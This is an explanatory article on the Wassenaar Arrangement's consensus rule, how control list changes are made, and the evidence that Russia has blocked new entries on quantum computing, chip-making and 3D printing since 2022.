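# The Wassenaar Arrangement's consensus rule and Russia's veto over control list updates

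## Why does every change to the lists need all 42 members to agree?

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on which weapons and dual-use items (goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses) each of them should subject to export controls. It is not based on a treaty and has no power to stop a shipment. Its main product is a pair of control lists, which the members revise once a year and write into their own export laws. All 42 must agree to any revision, so Russia, a member from the start, can block one on its own. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many governments and analysts have doubted that the lists can keep up with technology.

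The Wassenaar Arrangement is named after a suburb of The Hague where negotiators settled its outline in December 1995. Thirty-three states approved the founding document, known as the Initial Elements, in July 1996. Nine more have joined since, most recently India in 2017, according to the Arrangement's *About Us* page. The members now include the United States, Japan, South Korea, Turkey, Ukraine and every European Union country except Cyprus. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, regards the absence of major arms exporters such as China, Belarus and Israel as one of the Arrangement's limits.

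Wassenaar is one of five multilateral export control regimes, informal groups of supplier states that agree on common control lists. The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Zangger Committee cover nuclear technology, the Australia Group covers chemical and biological goods, and the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles. Wassenaar covers conventional arms and a wide range of industrial goods. Its stated purpose is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms by making its members more open and careful about what they sell. The founders had in mind Iraq, which had built up its military before the 1991 Gulf War with the help of loosely controlled exports from many countries.

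The Munitions List has 22 categories of military equipment. The List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies is much longer, with more than 1,000 items by the Wassenaar Arrangement Secretariat's count. Its nine categories include special materials, electronics, computers, lasers and aerospace. Two annexes list the sensitive and very sensitive items, on which members must give one another more detailed reports.

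States outside the Arrangement copy these lists, so when one member blocks a change, the effect extends well beyond the 42 members. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that a growing number of non-members apply the regimes' controls through their own laws. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted similar controls, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. One reason to copy the lists is that, since 2003, members have considered whether an applicant already uses them as a reference. Michael Lipson (1999), in *The Reincarnation of CoCom*, a study of the Arrangement's origins, adds that states seek membership partly to get better access to advanced Western technology. Copying the lists also saves a government from writing a thousand technical specifications of its own.

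### The rule and where it came from

A single sentence in section VII of the Initial Elements, reprinted in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), sets out the consensus rule: all decisions "will be reached by consensus of the Participating States". Section VIII repeats the requirement for admitting new members. The text contains no voting procedure, majority threshold or fallback for when agreement fails.

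The Wassenaar Arrangement does not define consensus. In diplomatic practice, the word means that no state objects, so an indifferent state can stay silent instead of voting yes. In 2004, the members amended one appendix through a "silence procedure", under which a text passes unless a state objects before a deadline. No provision grants any state a formal veto, but if one objection is enough to stop a decision, every member has an effective veto, whatever its size.

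The founding documents do not explain the rule, so the reasons for it have to be inferred from the circumstances. Part of the reason is that Wassenaar inherited the rule from its predecessor, CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which the United States and its allies set up in 1949 to restrict trade with the Soviet bloc. Lipson records that CoCom needed unanimity to add an item to its lists or remove one. When its 17 members dissolved it in March 1994, they kept using its lists until they had a replacement for CoCom. The other export control regimes also decide by consensus, so a majority rule would have been unusual.

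Consensus also suits the Arrangement because its members' commitments are political, with no legal force, and nobody can enforce them. Each government applies the lists through its own legislation and decides alone whether to license a particular export. If a majority could add a machine tool to the list over one member's objection, that member would have no legal duty to control the tool, and its manufacturers could sell what their competitors could not. Under the consensus rule, every government has at least accepted every line of the list, though that acceptance can be limited. In a footnote to the Initial Elements, Russia and Ukraine treat the dual-use list as a "reference list" that helps them select goods for control. The footnote also included France until 2009.

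This argument explains why the members wanted broad agreement, but it does less to explain why one state should be able to hold up the rest. The members could have let a large majority adopt an entry and allowed dissenters to opt out, and enforcement would have been no weaker than it already was. Russia is probably the better explanation for why the rule is so strict.

CoCom had treated Moscow as the target, but the new body was meant to include it as a partner, and Lipson describes Russian participation as the most contentious issue in two years of negotiation. At the end of 1994 the United States reportedly pressed to start without Russia, which would not give up contracts to supply Iran with submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. European governments answered that a regime without Russia would be neither effective nor legitimate. Washington gave way in June 1995, and Russia joined the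 talks that September along with Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. All 17 former CoCom states became founding members of a body of 33, so a simple majority rule would have let them outvote everyone else. It is hard to see Russia accepting that, or the other founders expecting it to.

The consensus rule caused trouble before the Arrangement was fully running. The first plenary, the decision-making meeting of all members, opened in Vienna in April 1996 and stalled over when a government should notify the others of an "undercut", a sale that another member has already refused to license. Most delegations wanted notification when the licence was issued, while Russia insisted on notification after the sale. The United States declined to go ahead with setting up the secretariat until Russia agreed. The members suspended the meeting, and in July Russia accepted the April text. Close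 allies could deadlock under the rule too. The July session failed to choose a head for the secretariat because neither the American nor the German candidate could gather enough support, and the December plenary also failed to choose one.

### Blocking a decision and vetoing an export

Members had two different veto powers under CoCom, and only one of them disappeared with it. Many descriptions of Wassenaar confuse the two when they stress that its members have no veto, and some reference works state flatly that no member can veto the organisation's decisions.

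A CoCom member that wanted to sell listed goods to the Soviet bloc had to notify the other members in advance and get their unanimous approval. France, for example, could stop an American company's shipment. Members lost this veto over each other's sales when CoCom ended. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* dates the change to January 1994, when the members moved to "national discretion" in licensing.

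The Initial Elements left export licensing decisions to each member. If Germany refuses to license a sensitive item for a buyer outside the Arrangement, Italy may still approve an essentially identical sale. Italy's only duty is to tell the other members, preferably within 30 days and no later than 60, and that duty lapses three years after the German refusal.

The United States would have liked a stronger arrangement but saw no way to get one. In his April 2000 testimony, *Wassenaar Arrangement and the Future of Multilateral Export Controls*, senior State Department adviser John Holum told a Senate committee that Wassenaar "is not, and cannot be, COCOM", whose targets had since become members, trading partners and in some cases treaty allies. A longer text of the testimony, in the Washington File's *State Dept.'s Holum on Multilateral Export Controls* (2000), gives three reasons why Washington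 had stopped asking for a veto over exports: the allies would never agree to one, it would slow American licensing because each case might need approval from as many as 33 governments, and it would let countries with less advanced industries decide which American products could be sold.

This reasoning does not apply to collective decisions, which still require unanimity. Russia can block a change to the Arrangement's list entry on lasers, but it cannot stop Germany from selling a laser to Brazil or from refusing to sell one.

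### How a proposal becomes law

A change to the lists starts when a member government submits a draft proposing a new entry, a different technical threshold, or a deletion. Members judge dual-use proposals by agreed criteria, including whether suppliers outside the Arrangement already offer the item, whether governments can control its export in practice, whether it can be specified clearly and objectively, and whether another regime already covers it.

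The draft then goes to the Experts Group, where technical specialists from the member states negotiate the wording over the year. The wording matters because the control lists define items by exact parameters. An entry for a camera or a computer has to cover the models with military value and leave out ordinary commercial ones, and a small change in a number can determine whether a whole product line is controlled. The specialists also keep in informal contact with their counterparts in the nuclear and missile regimes so that the lists fit together. The group can only recommend changes to the plenary, which normally meets once a year, in December, and decides whether to adopt them.

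After the plenary, the Secretariat publishes the new lists with a summary of the changes. In some countries an addition has no effect until the government amends the schedule to its export law, as Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* explains. In others, the law refers directly to the current Wassenaar list, so a new entry applies at once. Israel, a non-member, is in the latter group because its law cites the list "as periodically updated". The European Union is slower. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported in mid-September 2026 that the European Commission had updated the EU list to match decisions from 2025, about nine months after the plenary in early December.

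Suppose that the Netherlands proposes an entry for a new kind of chip-making machine, and that 41 members support it and one objects. The plenary has no procedure for adopting the entry over the objection, so the old text stands and the machine stays off the list unless an existing entry covers it. The objector does not have to explain its decision publicly. The Dutch can reword the proposal to meet the objection or bring it back the next year. The 41 supporters can also control the machine under their own laws, since the Initial Elements do not forbid members to control more than the lists require. But these would be separate national controls, and the many countries that copy the Wassenaar list would have no new entry to adopt.

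Removing an entry also requires consensus. If 41 members wanted to delete an entry and one objected, the entry would stay. In December 2025 the plenary removed entries on certain temperature sensors and on underwater vision and light systems, which the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) describes as having no remaining military significance. Those deletions needed the consent of every member, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Russia can therefore veto the addition of a new chip-making tool, but it cannot alone remove the hundreds of items that Western governments placed on the lists before 2022 or loosen their thresholds.

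Admitting a new member also requires consensus. In the 1990s Russia asked the other members to admit Belarus and Kazakhstan, its partners in a customs union, and neither is a member today. Replacing consensus with majority voting would itself require consensus. So would expelling a member, and the Initial Elements contain no procedure for doing that.

A control list becomes less useful if it is not updated as technology changes. An entry that defines a controlled computer by its performance may eventually cover ordinary commercial machines while missing designs that nobody had thought of when members wrote it. CSIS estimates that adding a new technology can take up to three years, and blames the need for unanimity among 42 states, the single plenary each year and the difficulty of removing Russia. The annual schedule alone could account for much of the delay. A proposal that is not ready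 in December waits a year for the next decision, so two extra rounds of technical drafting are enough to stretch the process to three years, even if no government objects on political grounds. National legislation then adds more months. A slow proposal is therefore not necessarily the result of a Russian veto.

### Why outsiders rarely see who objected

Outsiders have difficulty telling the two apart because the members deliberate in private. Section IX of the Initial Elements treats the information they exchange as "privileged diplomatic communications" and extends the protection to any discussion among them, including the bargaining over the lists. The rule encourages members to share information about refused licences, the names of suspect buyers and details of other countries' weapons programmes. They would share less if they expected it to become public.

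The public sees only the outcome. The chair issues a short statement after each plenary, and the Secretariat posts the revised lists. The two-page 2025 statement names the entries that members updated or removed, but does not mention proposals that failed, who submitted them or who objected. It reports that members "reviewed the progress of current membership applications" but does not identify any applicants. Readers can compare two years' lists to find every change the members made, but neither list shows which proposals were blocked.

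Accounts of disagreement therefore come from people who attended the meetings, or from governments that choose to discuss them. The April 1996 quarrel is known in detail because delegates described it to reporters, usually anonymously.

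## What has Russia blocked, and how do we know?

The 1996 quarrel over undercuts was about reporting sales, not which goods to control. The members established their first control lists that year.

Later complaints about Russia often mix the two issues. Resisting the exchange of information about arms sales makes it harder for other members to spot a dangerous build-up but leaves the control lists intact, while blocking a list change leaves a technology without a common control. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023), for example, states both that Russia obstructed list updates "on occasion" and that it tended to use the information exchange to gather intelligence. It does not give an item or a year for any blocked update, so it does not establish how often Russia used its effective veto in the 2000s and 2010s.

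The additions Russia accepted are easier to document, since none could pass without its consent. Members have revised the lists every year since 1996, according to *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers US dual-use controls. In 2017 and 2018 they added two military explosives to the Munitions List, one of which outperforms many explosives in wide use. Russia was already under Western sanctions for annexing Crimea, so bad relations with the West did not by themselves stop work on the lists.

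### The December 2021 round

The last round of control list updates before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine went further. The Wassenaar Arrangement published the new lists on 22 December 2021, nine weeks before the invasion. Two American rules show what the members had agreed.

The first, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022), covers four additions that the US government considered urgent enough to bring into force early. Two are gallium oxide and diamond substrates, which are base materials for electronics that should withstand higher voltages and temperatures than existing devices. A third is pressure gain combustion technology, which could make gas turbines more than 10 per cent more efficient and also has uses in rockets and hypersonic vehicles.

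The fourth is software for designing chips with gate-all-around field-effect transistors (GAAFETs). A transistor's gate switches the current in a channel. In this design the gate surrounds the channel, which reduces leakage and lets manufacturers make transistors smaller. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the design as key to chips of the 3-nanometre generation and below. The new entry covers software specially designed to turn an abstract description of such a chip's logic into the finished layout a factory needs, or to optimise its power use or timing.

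The second rule implemented the rest of the round, much of which loosened controls. Members raised the performance threshold for controlled computers from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops because ordinary commercial servers would soon exceed the old one. They raised the power threshold for one class of semiconductor laser from 15 to 25 watts, and stopped controlling certain silicone fluids that countries outside the Arrangement had learned to make. They also tightened some entries. For example, a control on 3D printing equipment for making turbine blades and similar parts now covers equipment designed for superalloys, the heat-resistant metals used in engines, regardless of which parts it makes.

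Russia therefore accepted a control on a tool for designing the world's most advanced chips while its army was massing on Ukraine's borders. It evidently did not see every control on advanced technology as a threat at the time, so its later conduct looks like a change of policy.

### The proposals that failed

The details of the failed proposals are public because European governments decided to adopt the controls themselves. In their *Declaration on the Temporary List of dual-use goods*, the EU governments that belong to the Arrangement say there is "broad consensus" among its members for a set of new entries. They blame the failure to adopt them on the "continued, instrumental use of technical study reserves".

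A study reserve is a delegation's statement that it needs more time to examine a proposal. Such reserves are normal in technical negotiations, but a proposal cannot reach consensus while one is in place. A delegation that keeps renewing its reserve can therefore block a proposal indefinitely without openly opposing it. The signatories call this practice "instrumental", which implies that the technical doubts were a pretext.

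The annex to the declaration, *Technical Proposals*, contains about 20 draft entries, most of them in electronics. It also proposes controls on software and technology for developing or producing the listed goods.

The proposed entry for quantum computers is based on a machine's size and accuracy. Size is the number of working physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Accuracy is measured by the average error of a standard operation on two neighbouring qubits. A machine with 34 to 99 qubits would need a licence if its error was no more than one in 10,000, and one with 100 to 199 qubits if its error was no more than one in 1,000. The error threshold rises in further steps, and from 2,000 qubits the control would apply regardless of accuracy. Quantum annealers, a different type of machine, would be exempt.

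Other drafts cover the equipment around the computer. They include refrigerators with a specified cooling power that can stay at or below 0.1 kelvin for more than 48 hours, amplifiers for very faint signals, chips that work near absolute zero, and isotopically purified silicon and germanium.

**Semiconductor manufacturing.** A revised entry on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, would cover any machine whose light source has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres. It would also cover machines with a wavelength of 193 nanometres or more if they can print features of 45 nanometres or less and align successive layers to within 1.5 nanometres. Under the draft, the smallest feature size is the wavelength multiplied by 0.25 and divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how much light the lens gathers. A 193-nanometre machine with an aperture of 1.35 has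 a calculated feature size of about 36 nanometres, so it would meet the size test. With an aperture of 0.93, the size is about 52 nanometres and the machine would not be controlled.

The annex also lists masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography and the pellicles that protect them from dust, as well as machines that deposit thin layers of tungsten, cobalt or ruthenium. One entry covers etching tools that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon. Manufacturers need this capability to free the channels of gate-all-around transistors (GAAFETs). Another entry would control the technology for developing or producing GAAFET chips, including "process recipes", the exact settings for each manufacturing step.

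In December 2021 Russia agreed to control the software for designing GAAFET chips, but after the invasion the members could not agree to control the know-how for making them. The comparison is unusually close, and it fits a political explanation better than a technical one, although the second proposal may have raised harder technical questions.

**Advanced computing chips.** The draft rates a chip by its "total processing performance", which is roughly the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 6,000, the draft's main threshold. A lower threshold would apply to chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. Computers and circuit boards containing a controlled chip would also need a licence. The draft is evidently a working version,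 and the final proposal may have been different.

**Additive manufacturing.** The proposed control would cover an industrial metal 3D printer only if it melts or fuses the metal with a laser, electron beam or electric arc, works in an inert gas or a vacuum, monitors the process through built-in sensors, and corrects itself during the build in response to their readings. A separate entry covers certain metal powders treated to prevent defects as the printed part solidifies.

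### How good is the evidence against Russia?

The declaration does not identify who entered the study reserves, so that evidence has to come from other sources. It is better for some technologies than for others.

The evidence is most direct for quantum computing. In *The multilateral export control regimes*, a section of SIPRI's 2024 yearbook, Brockmann and Héau write that Russia "reportedly blocked" American proposals on certain quantum technologies. They cite a public talk by Alan Estevez, then the US Under Secretary of Commerce who headed the bureau that runs American dual-use export controls. Estevez was well placed to know what had happened to the proposals, but his government was in open conflict with Moscow over Ukraine, and the word "reportedly" suggests that Brockmann and Héau had no independent confirmation.

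For chip-making equipment, the early evidence is only a prediction of a veto. In March 2023 the Dutch minister for foreign trade announced national controls on advanced chip-making machines and indicated that the Netherlands would propose similar ones in Wassenaar. Brockmann and Héau report that the minister thought consensus unlikely and said that Russia might block the proposal.

Better evidence came in October 2025, when a briefing from the European Parliament's research service described the technologies the EU had just added to its own control list as ones Russia had blocked. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), a trade journal's account of the briefing, lists quantum technology, equipment for making and testing semiconductors, and advanced computing circuits among the additions. This is the clearest statement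 that Russia blocked controls on chip-making tools and computing chips, though it comes from parliamentary researchers who do not take part in the negotiations.

The evidence that Russia blocked controls on additive manufacturing is more indirect. 3D printers appear in the annex of stalled proposals, and SIPRI researchers wrote in June 2026 that the Arrangement had discussed controls on them which the EU and individual states later adopted. They also say in general terms that Russia has used its position to veto new entries. Together, these statements make a Russian veto likely, but none of them describes Russia objecting to controls on 3D printers.

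Official European statements about the list as a whole became firmer over time. In January 2024, the European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) said only that Russia "is reported to be hampering the adoption of new controls". That May, Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's top trade official, referred to controls "where formal adoption is blocked by Russia", according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU pursuing new law to adopt Wassenaar controls vetoed by Russia* (2024). The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025) states that the regimes made few list changes in 2024 because of "the behaviour of Russia" after its attack on Ukraine. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, which covers 2025, likewise says that several additions failed because of "a Russian veto".

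These sources are less independent of one another than one might expect from their number, because most of the information probably comes from American and European delegates who sat in the same meetings and had the same quarrel with Russia. However, 26 of the EU's 27 governments attend those meetings, and it would have been risky for the Commission to put a false account of them in a legal document that all 26 would read. It is harder to rule out that another member also had doubts and was content to let Russia object, because "broad consensus" does not mean that the other 41 members were all in favour.

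*A new configuration of strategic trade control regimes?* (European Studies Unit, University of Liège, 2024) treats Russian obstruction as one of several causes of delay. It also points to the difficulty of defining controls on surveillance technology and of finishing the technical discussions on quantum computing. The report came from an October 2023 meeting of academics, officials and industry representatives in Belgium. Brockmann and Héau add that members had been discussing emerging technologies for several years, and that a control can be partly out of date before anyone agrees on it.

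Technical difficulty probably explains part of the delay in 2022 and 2023, but it is a less convincing explanation for 2025. According to the Commission's memorandum, the member states reported on 23 May 2025 that they had accepted "further commitments" to control additional items, apparently those in the declaration. If 26 governments could agree on error rates for a quantum computer and the temperature of a deposition chamber, most of the technical work was finished. The remaining step was approval by consensus, which any single member can block.

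### New members and chairs

Russia can use the same power to keep countries out. Montenegro began trying to join about ten years ago and says it meets all the conditions. Its government wrote in a document that "Russia has been obstructing the process of accepting new members for some time" and that the outcome will depend particularly on Russia's position. Radio Free Europe quoted the document in a November 2025 report, which the Balkan news site The Geopost republished as *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). The Russian embassy did not respond when Radio Free Europe asked whether Moscow was blocking the application, and why.

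Montenegro has an interest in this explanation, because joining the Arrangement is one of its tasks for joining the EU, and the document was part of its response to a Commission report that had found no progress. The accusation is still plausible. Montenegro joined NATO in 2017 against strong Russian opposition, while India, which has much better relations with Moscow, entered the Arrangement that same year.

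The other cases in the region are less clear. The Commission says one participating state has blocked Albania's accession, but does not name the state. A military analyst told Radio Free Europe that Serbia is also waiting to join. Serbia is outside NATO and on friendly terms with Russia, so Russian hostility to NATO cannot explain its wait. Either Russia is holding up all new members, as the Montenegrin document suggests, or some other state objects to Serbia.

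Disputes over chairs have done more damage in other export control regimes than in Wassenaar. Russia also belongs to the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Brockmann and Héau write that in 2023 it prevented agreement on future chairs and on public statements. Russia seemed willing to accept very few countries as chair. Brazil chaired both regimes for much of the same period, although other states had volunteered.

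The missile regime then held no plenary in 2025 because its members could not agree on a chair, according to the *Implementation Progress Report 2025* (2025) from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The nuclear group also deadlocked over its next plenary chair, though members confirmed Argentina to carry out the chair's functions until the end of 2026. The report does not name the country responsible in either case. In Wassenaar, by contrast, India handed the plenary chair to Italy, a NATO and EU member, on schedule in January 2024, and Canada and Austria took over two of the subsidiary bodies. Russia must have consented to those appointments, or at least not objected.

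### Russia's reasons

Most explanations of Russia's conduct come from Western analysts. The Liège report describes the obstruction as a response to sanctions from many of the regimes' members. In CSIS's broader account, Russia stays in the Arrangement to preserve its international standing, keep the body from turning against it, and veto proposals that could harm its economic or security interests.

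Sanctions give Russia a grievance about the lists. Wassenaar's entries are supposed to apply to exports to any country, with no official target. But in February 2022 the EU banned the export to Russia of almost everything on its dual-use list, which reproduces the Wassenaar entries. From Moscow's point of view, agreeing to a new entry would mean helping to extend the sanctions against Russia. A new entry could also make the goods harder for Russia to obtain through third countries, since many non-members copy the list and would begin to require licences.

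The sanctions also undid part of the original bargain. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, records that the 1993 plans to replace CoCom came with a promise to remove obstacles to Russia's access to the world high-technology market. Russia can no longer expect that benefit from membership, so it has less reason to make concessions to keep it.

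Russia may block entries on chip-making tools to protect its supplies, but that would not explain why it blocks the chair of the missile regime or Montenegro's application, since neither affects what it can buy. Those cases look more like retaliation, or an effort to show that the regimes cannot function without Russian consent. But retaliation alone would not explain why Russia has kept agreeing to smaller list changes since 2022.

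## Have the plenaries since 2022 been deadlocked?

Russia agreed to some control list changes at every plenary from 2022 to 2025, so the regime has not stopped entirely. Whether it is effectively paralysed depends on how important those changes were.

Most of what outsiders know about the plenaries comes from the statement the chair issues at the end of each one. This statement is the chair's own and needs no consensus, which is why, according to Brockmann's chapter on 2022 in the SIPRI yearbook, Ireland could report in the usual way as chair that year. The Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group try to publish statements that all their members approve, but in both 2022 and 2023 the members could not agree on a text. After the missile regime's 2022 plenary, the Swiss chair instead published a short message for the regime's 35th anniversary and then, two months after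 the meeting, a report of its own. In 2023 the incoming Brazilian chair of the nuclear group could only post information on a page of its website called "Chair's corner".

A chair's statement issued on time therefore does not show political agreement. Wassenaar's chairs have also kept their statements bland. None of the four since 2022 mentions the invasion of Ukraine, while the Australia Group, to which Russia does not belong, strongly condemned Russia's actions in 2022. The list changes reported in the statements are better evidence of agreement, because each needed the consent of both Russia and Ukraine.

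### What the members adopted

The table sorts the changes that the chairs chose to mention.

| Plenary and chair | New controls | Updated or clarified | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, Ireland | Supersonic flight technology; rim-driven motors for submarines | Computers, lasers, submunitions and grenades, aircraft ground equipment, satellite navigation jammers, inertial measurement equipment | None named |
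| 2023, India | Equipment for producing certain electronic components | High-performance electronics, sonar, optical sensors, rocket propulsion, encryption, lawful interception | None named |
| 2024, Italy | Sub-orbital spacecraft and their components; technology for producing metal alloy powders | Control systems for submersibles, directed-energy weapons, coated substrates for chip-making | None named |
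| 2025, Japan | None named | Lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed survey equipment, parachutes and paragliders, ceramic composites | Certain temperature sensors; underwater vision and light systems |

By 2022, the members had gone without a regular plenary meeting since 2019 because of the pandemic. They submitted 105 proposals for the 2022 review of the lists, by Brockmann's count. Nobody has published the number that passed, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) gives an idea of the scale. This American rule revised 14 entries and added the phrase "For the purposes of" to technical notes in 55 entries without changing their substance.

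The two new controls named in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) differ in how much they added. One covers rim-driven motors, which turn a propeller from its outer edge instead of through a central shaft, and which the existing entries on marine propulsion did not adequately cover. The other, on supersonic technology, added less. The members already controlled engines that can keep an aircraft above the speed of sound for more than 30 minutes, along with the know-how for them. In 2022 they agreed to release such engines once a civil aviation authority has certified them for a civil aircraft, as they already did for subsonic engines. The new entry keeps the most important development know-how under control after that release.

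Other changes loosened the lists. Members raised the power threshold for one type of green laser from 50 to 80 watts, partly because several Chinese companies already made lasers in that range. They also raised a limit on laser diodes to accommodate the distance sensors used in cars.

In 2022 the members removed the notes that had limited the validity of their earlier controls on sub-orbital craft, lawful interception technology and digital investigation tools. This may have been their most telling decision that year. A single objection would presumably have let the controls expire, so Russia had an easy opportunity to weaken the lists and did not take it.

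The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) mentions new controls on production equipment for "certain electronic components" but doesn't specify the components. According to an EU table, the *Summary of Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2021/821 for 2024*, members in 2023 extended an entry on machines that grow thin crystal layers to cover gallium oxide, a material for high-voltage chips whose substrates they had begun to control in 2021. They also added a chemical, iodine pentafluoride.

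Many of the other changes relaxed controls or tidied the wording. The threshold for several kinds of high-frequency electronics rose from 90 to 110 gigahertz, and an exemption for small mobile-network equipment now extends to 32 simultaneous users instead of 16. In the sensor entries, drafters replaced "better" with "less (better)" to make clear that a lower number means higher accuracy. The computer category did not change.

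The gallium oxide change shows that Russia did not oppose every control related to chip production, even in the second year of the war. But the change was small and affected a niche of the semiconductor industry, not the lithography machines and computing chips in the stalled proposals.

In 2024, members added sub-orbital spacecraft to the Munitions List, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024). They also added ultrasonic atomisation, which turns molten metal into fine powder, to the production methods in an existing dual-use entry. High-performance metal 3D printers use such powders, but a proposed control on the printers themselves remained stalled.

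The chair's 2025 statement was the first since the invasion to mention no new controls. It listed only updates, clarifications and the two removals. Its wording does not rule out additions that the chair thought too minor to mention, and later European documents do not settle the matter. The Brussels Times reported that the EU's 2026 list update combined the plenary's decisions with further commitments that EU governments had accepted separately, so an entry that is new to the EU list did not necessarily come from the plenary. It is still hard to imagine the chair leaving out an important new control, since the statement mentioned even paragliders.

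**2026.** The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, with South Korea in the chair and a celebration of the Arrangement's 30th anniversary. As of early December, no chair's statement or revised list from that meeting had appeared. The four previous plenaries ended between 30 November and 5 December, and each chair issued a statement on the closing day. In 2025 the revised lists followed one day later, according to the University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025). The lack of documents in 2026 is little evidence of how the negotiations went, because a meeting later in the month would explain it as well as a failed one would.

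Molnár, the head of the secretariat, gave no public hint of trouble beforehand. In *General Debate Statement* (Molnár, 2026), his August speech to the members of the Arms Trade Treaty, he called the control lists "a global standard" that is "updated annually" and mentioned regular discussions with 45 partner countries. He did not mention Russia or stalled proposals, but that is to be expected from an official who works for all 42 members. His appointment counts slightly in the regime's favour, because the members agreed on him, a Hungarian diplomat, in the first year of the war, whereas the founders failed twice in 1996 to choose a head of secretariat.

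### Paralysed, or working on small things?

Russia's veto of new dual-use listings has "effectively stalled" progress in the Arrangement since 2022, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025), an article in the electronics trade press. Brockmann and Héau describe a group of researchers and former officials, mostly American, who questioned whether the regimes that include Russia have a future. Some of them, including authors at CSIS, proposed creating a new regime.

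Members added submarine propulsion systems to the dual-use list in 2022, gallium oxide equipment in 2023 and a powder-making process in 2024. The claim that Russia has vetoed new dual-use listings since 2022 is therefore not literally true.

The claim that the plenaries have been deadlocked is much stronger if it means that they failed to adopt the more important controls. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), an EU table of changes, allows a rough comparison because it covers both what the regimes agreed in 2024 and what the EU added without them. Only one wholly new dual-use item in the table, ultrasonic atomisation, clearly came from the Wassenaar plenary. The table also contains more than 20 new entries that the plenary had not adopted, including quantum computers, lithography equipment and advanced integrated circuits. Counting entries is crude,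 since one may matter more than ten others, but here the unadopted entries were also the more important ones.

It is fairer to compare the plenaries since 2022 with the December 2021 round than with what critics hoped for, because Russia was already a difficult member in 2021. That round also loosened many entries, but it added a control on chip design software, and the members have added nothing comparable since.

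SIPRI's researchers accept that the major proposals failed but disagree with others about what this implies. Their yearbooks record "incremental updates" and continuing technical discussions in every year of the war. In a June 2026 commentary, SIPRI's Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta wrote that Wassenaar had given governments a place to discuss controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing, which the EU and individual states later adopted. They add that proposals to replace the regimes have attracted little support, which they take as a sign that the regimes do something nobody else does. According to SIPRI's summary for 2025, there were no significant efforts to dismantle the existing instruments, which suggests that many states still value them.

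The argument about the technical talks is partly persuasive. Somebody had to decide which error rates make a quantum computer worth controlling, and it helped to have specialists from dozens of countries work on the same draft. But the members set up more than a forum for discussion, and states outside the regime that copy the Wassenaar lists have nothing new to copy when talks don't change those lists. The lack of support for a replacement is also weak evidence that the regime works well, since governments may keep an unsatisfactory body because building another would be difficult.

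Brockmann also argued in SIPRI's chapter on 2022 that critics of the regimes often mix the aims of geopolitical competition and national security with the regimes' own aims of non-proliferation and international stability. A year later, he and Héau made the same point about Wassenaar. American controls on advanced chips were directed at China, whereas the entries on Wassenaar's control lists are not aimed at any country.

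This is partly right, because a government that wants to keep advanced chip-making machines out of China needs its allies to refuse licences. Critics tend to overlook that Wassenaar could not have required them to, even if Russia had accepted every proposal.

The stalled proposals were within the regime's scope, whatever some of their supporters hoped to achieve against China. The drafts name no country, and by controlling chip design software in 2021 the members had accepted that tools for making advanced chips belong on the list. Their failure to agree on closely related goods is therefore a failure to do the regime's ordinary work.

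The plenaries since 2022 appear to have been partially deadlocked. Members can still correct, relax and occasionally extend the control lists, which helps companies that would otherwise need licences for goods their Chinese competitors sell freely. But the plenaries have added almost none of the technologies that governments most wanted to list after 2022, and by 2025 even the smaller additions seem to have stopped.

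### Causes of delay besides Russia

Some of the difficult proposals would have taken years in any case. At a conference in Brussels in October 2022, the Wassenaar secretariat described the emerging technologies under discussion, including quantum technologies, 3D printing, the interception of communications and the jamming of drones. Drawing on that presentation, Brockmann judged that the members would probably need more time to agree on them "irrespective of the geopolitical situation". Exact technical thresholds can also go out of date quickly.

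The 2022 revision of the controls on computer technology shows how fast a control can become outdated. The old entry covered software and know-how for developing computers above 15 weighted teraflops, a measure of computing performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that companies could now link up to eight processors without special skill. It expected a single processor to reach 2 weighted teraflops within a year and 2.5 by 2025, so eight together would reach 16, just over the old limit, and then 20. Members therefore raised the threshold to 24, only 4 above the 2025 forecast. Without the change, know-how for assembling fairly ordinary machines would have needed a licence.

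The United States put that decision into effect in October 2023, ten months after the plenary. The EU took longer with the decisions of December 2025, which became law on 20 November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a software company's guide for exporters. When members agree on a number in a fast-moving field, they have to guess where the technology will be a year or more later.

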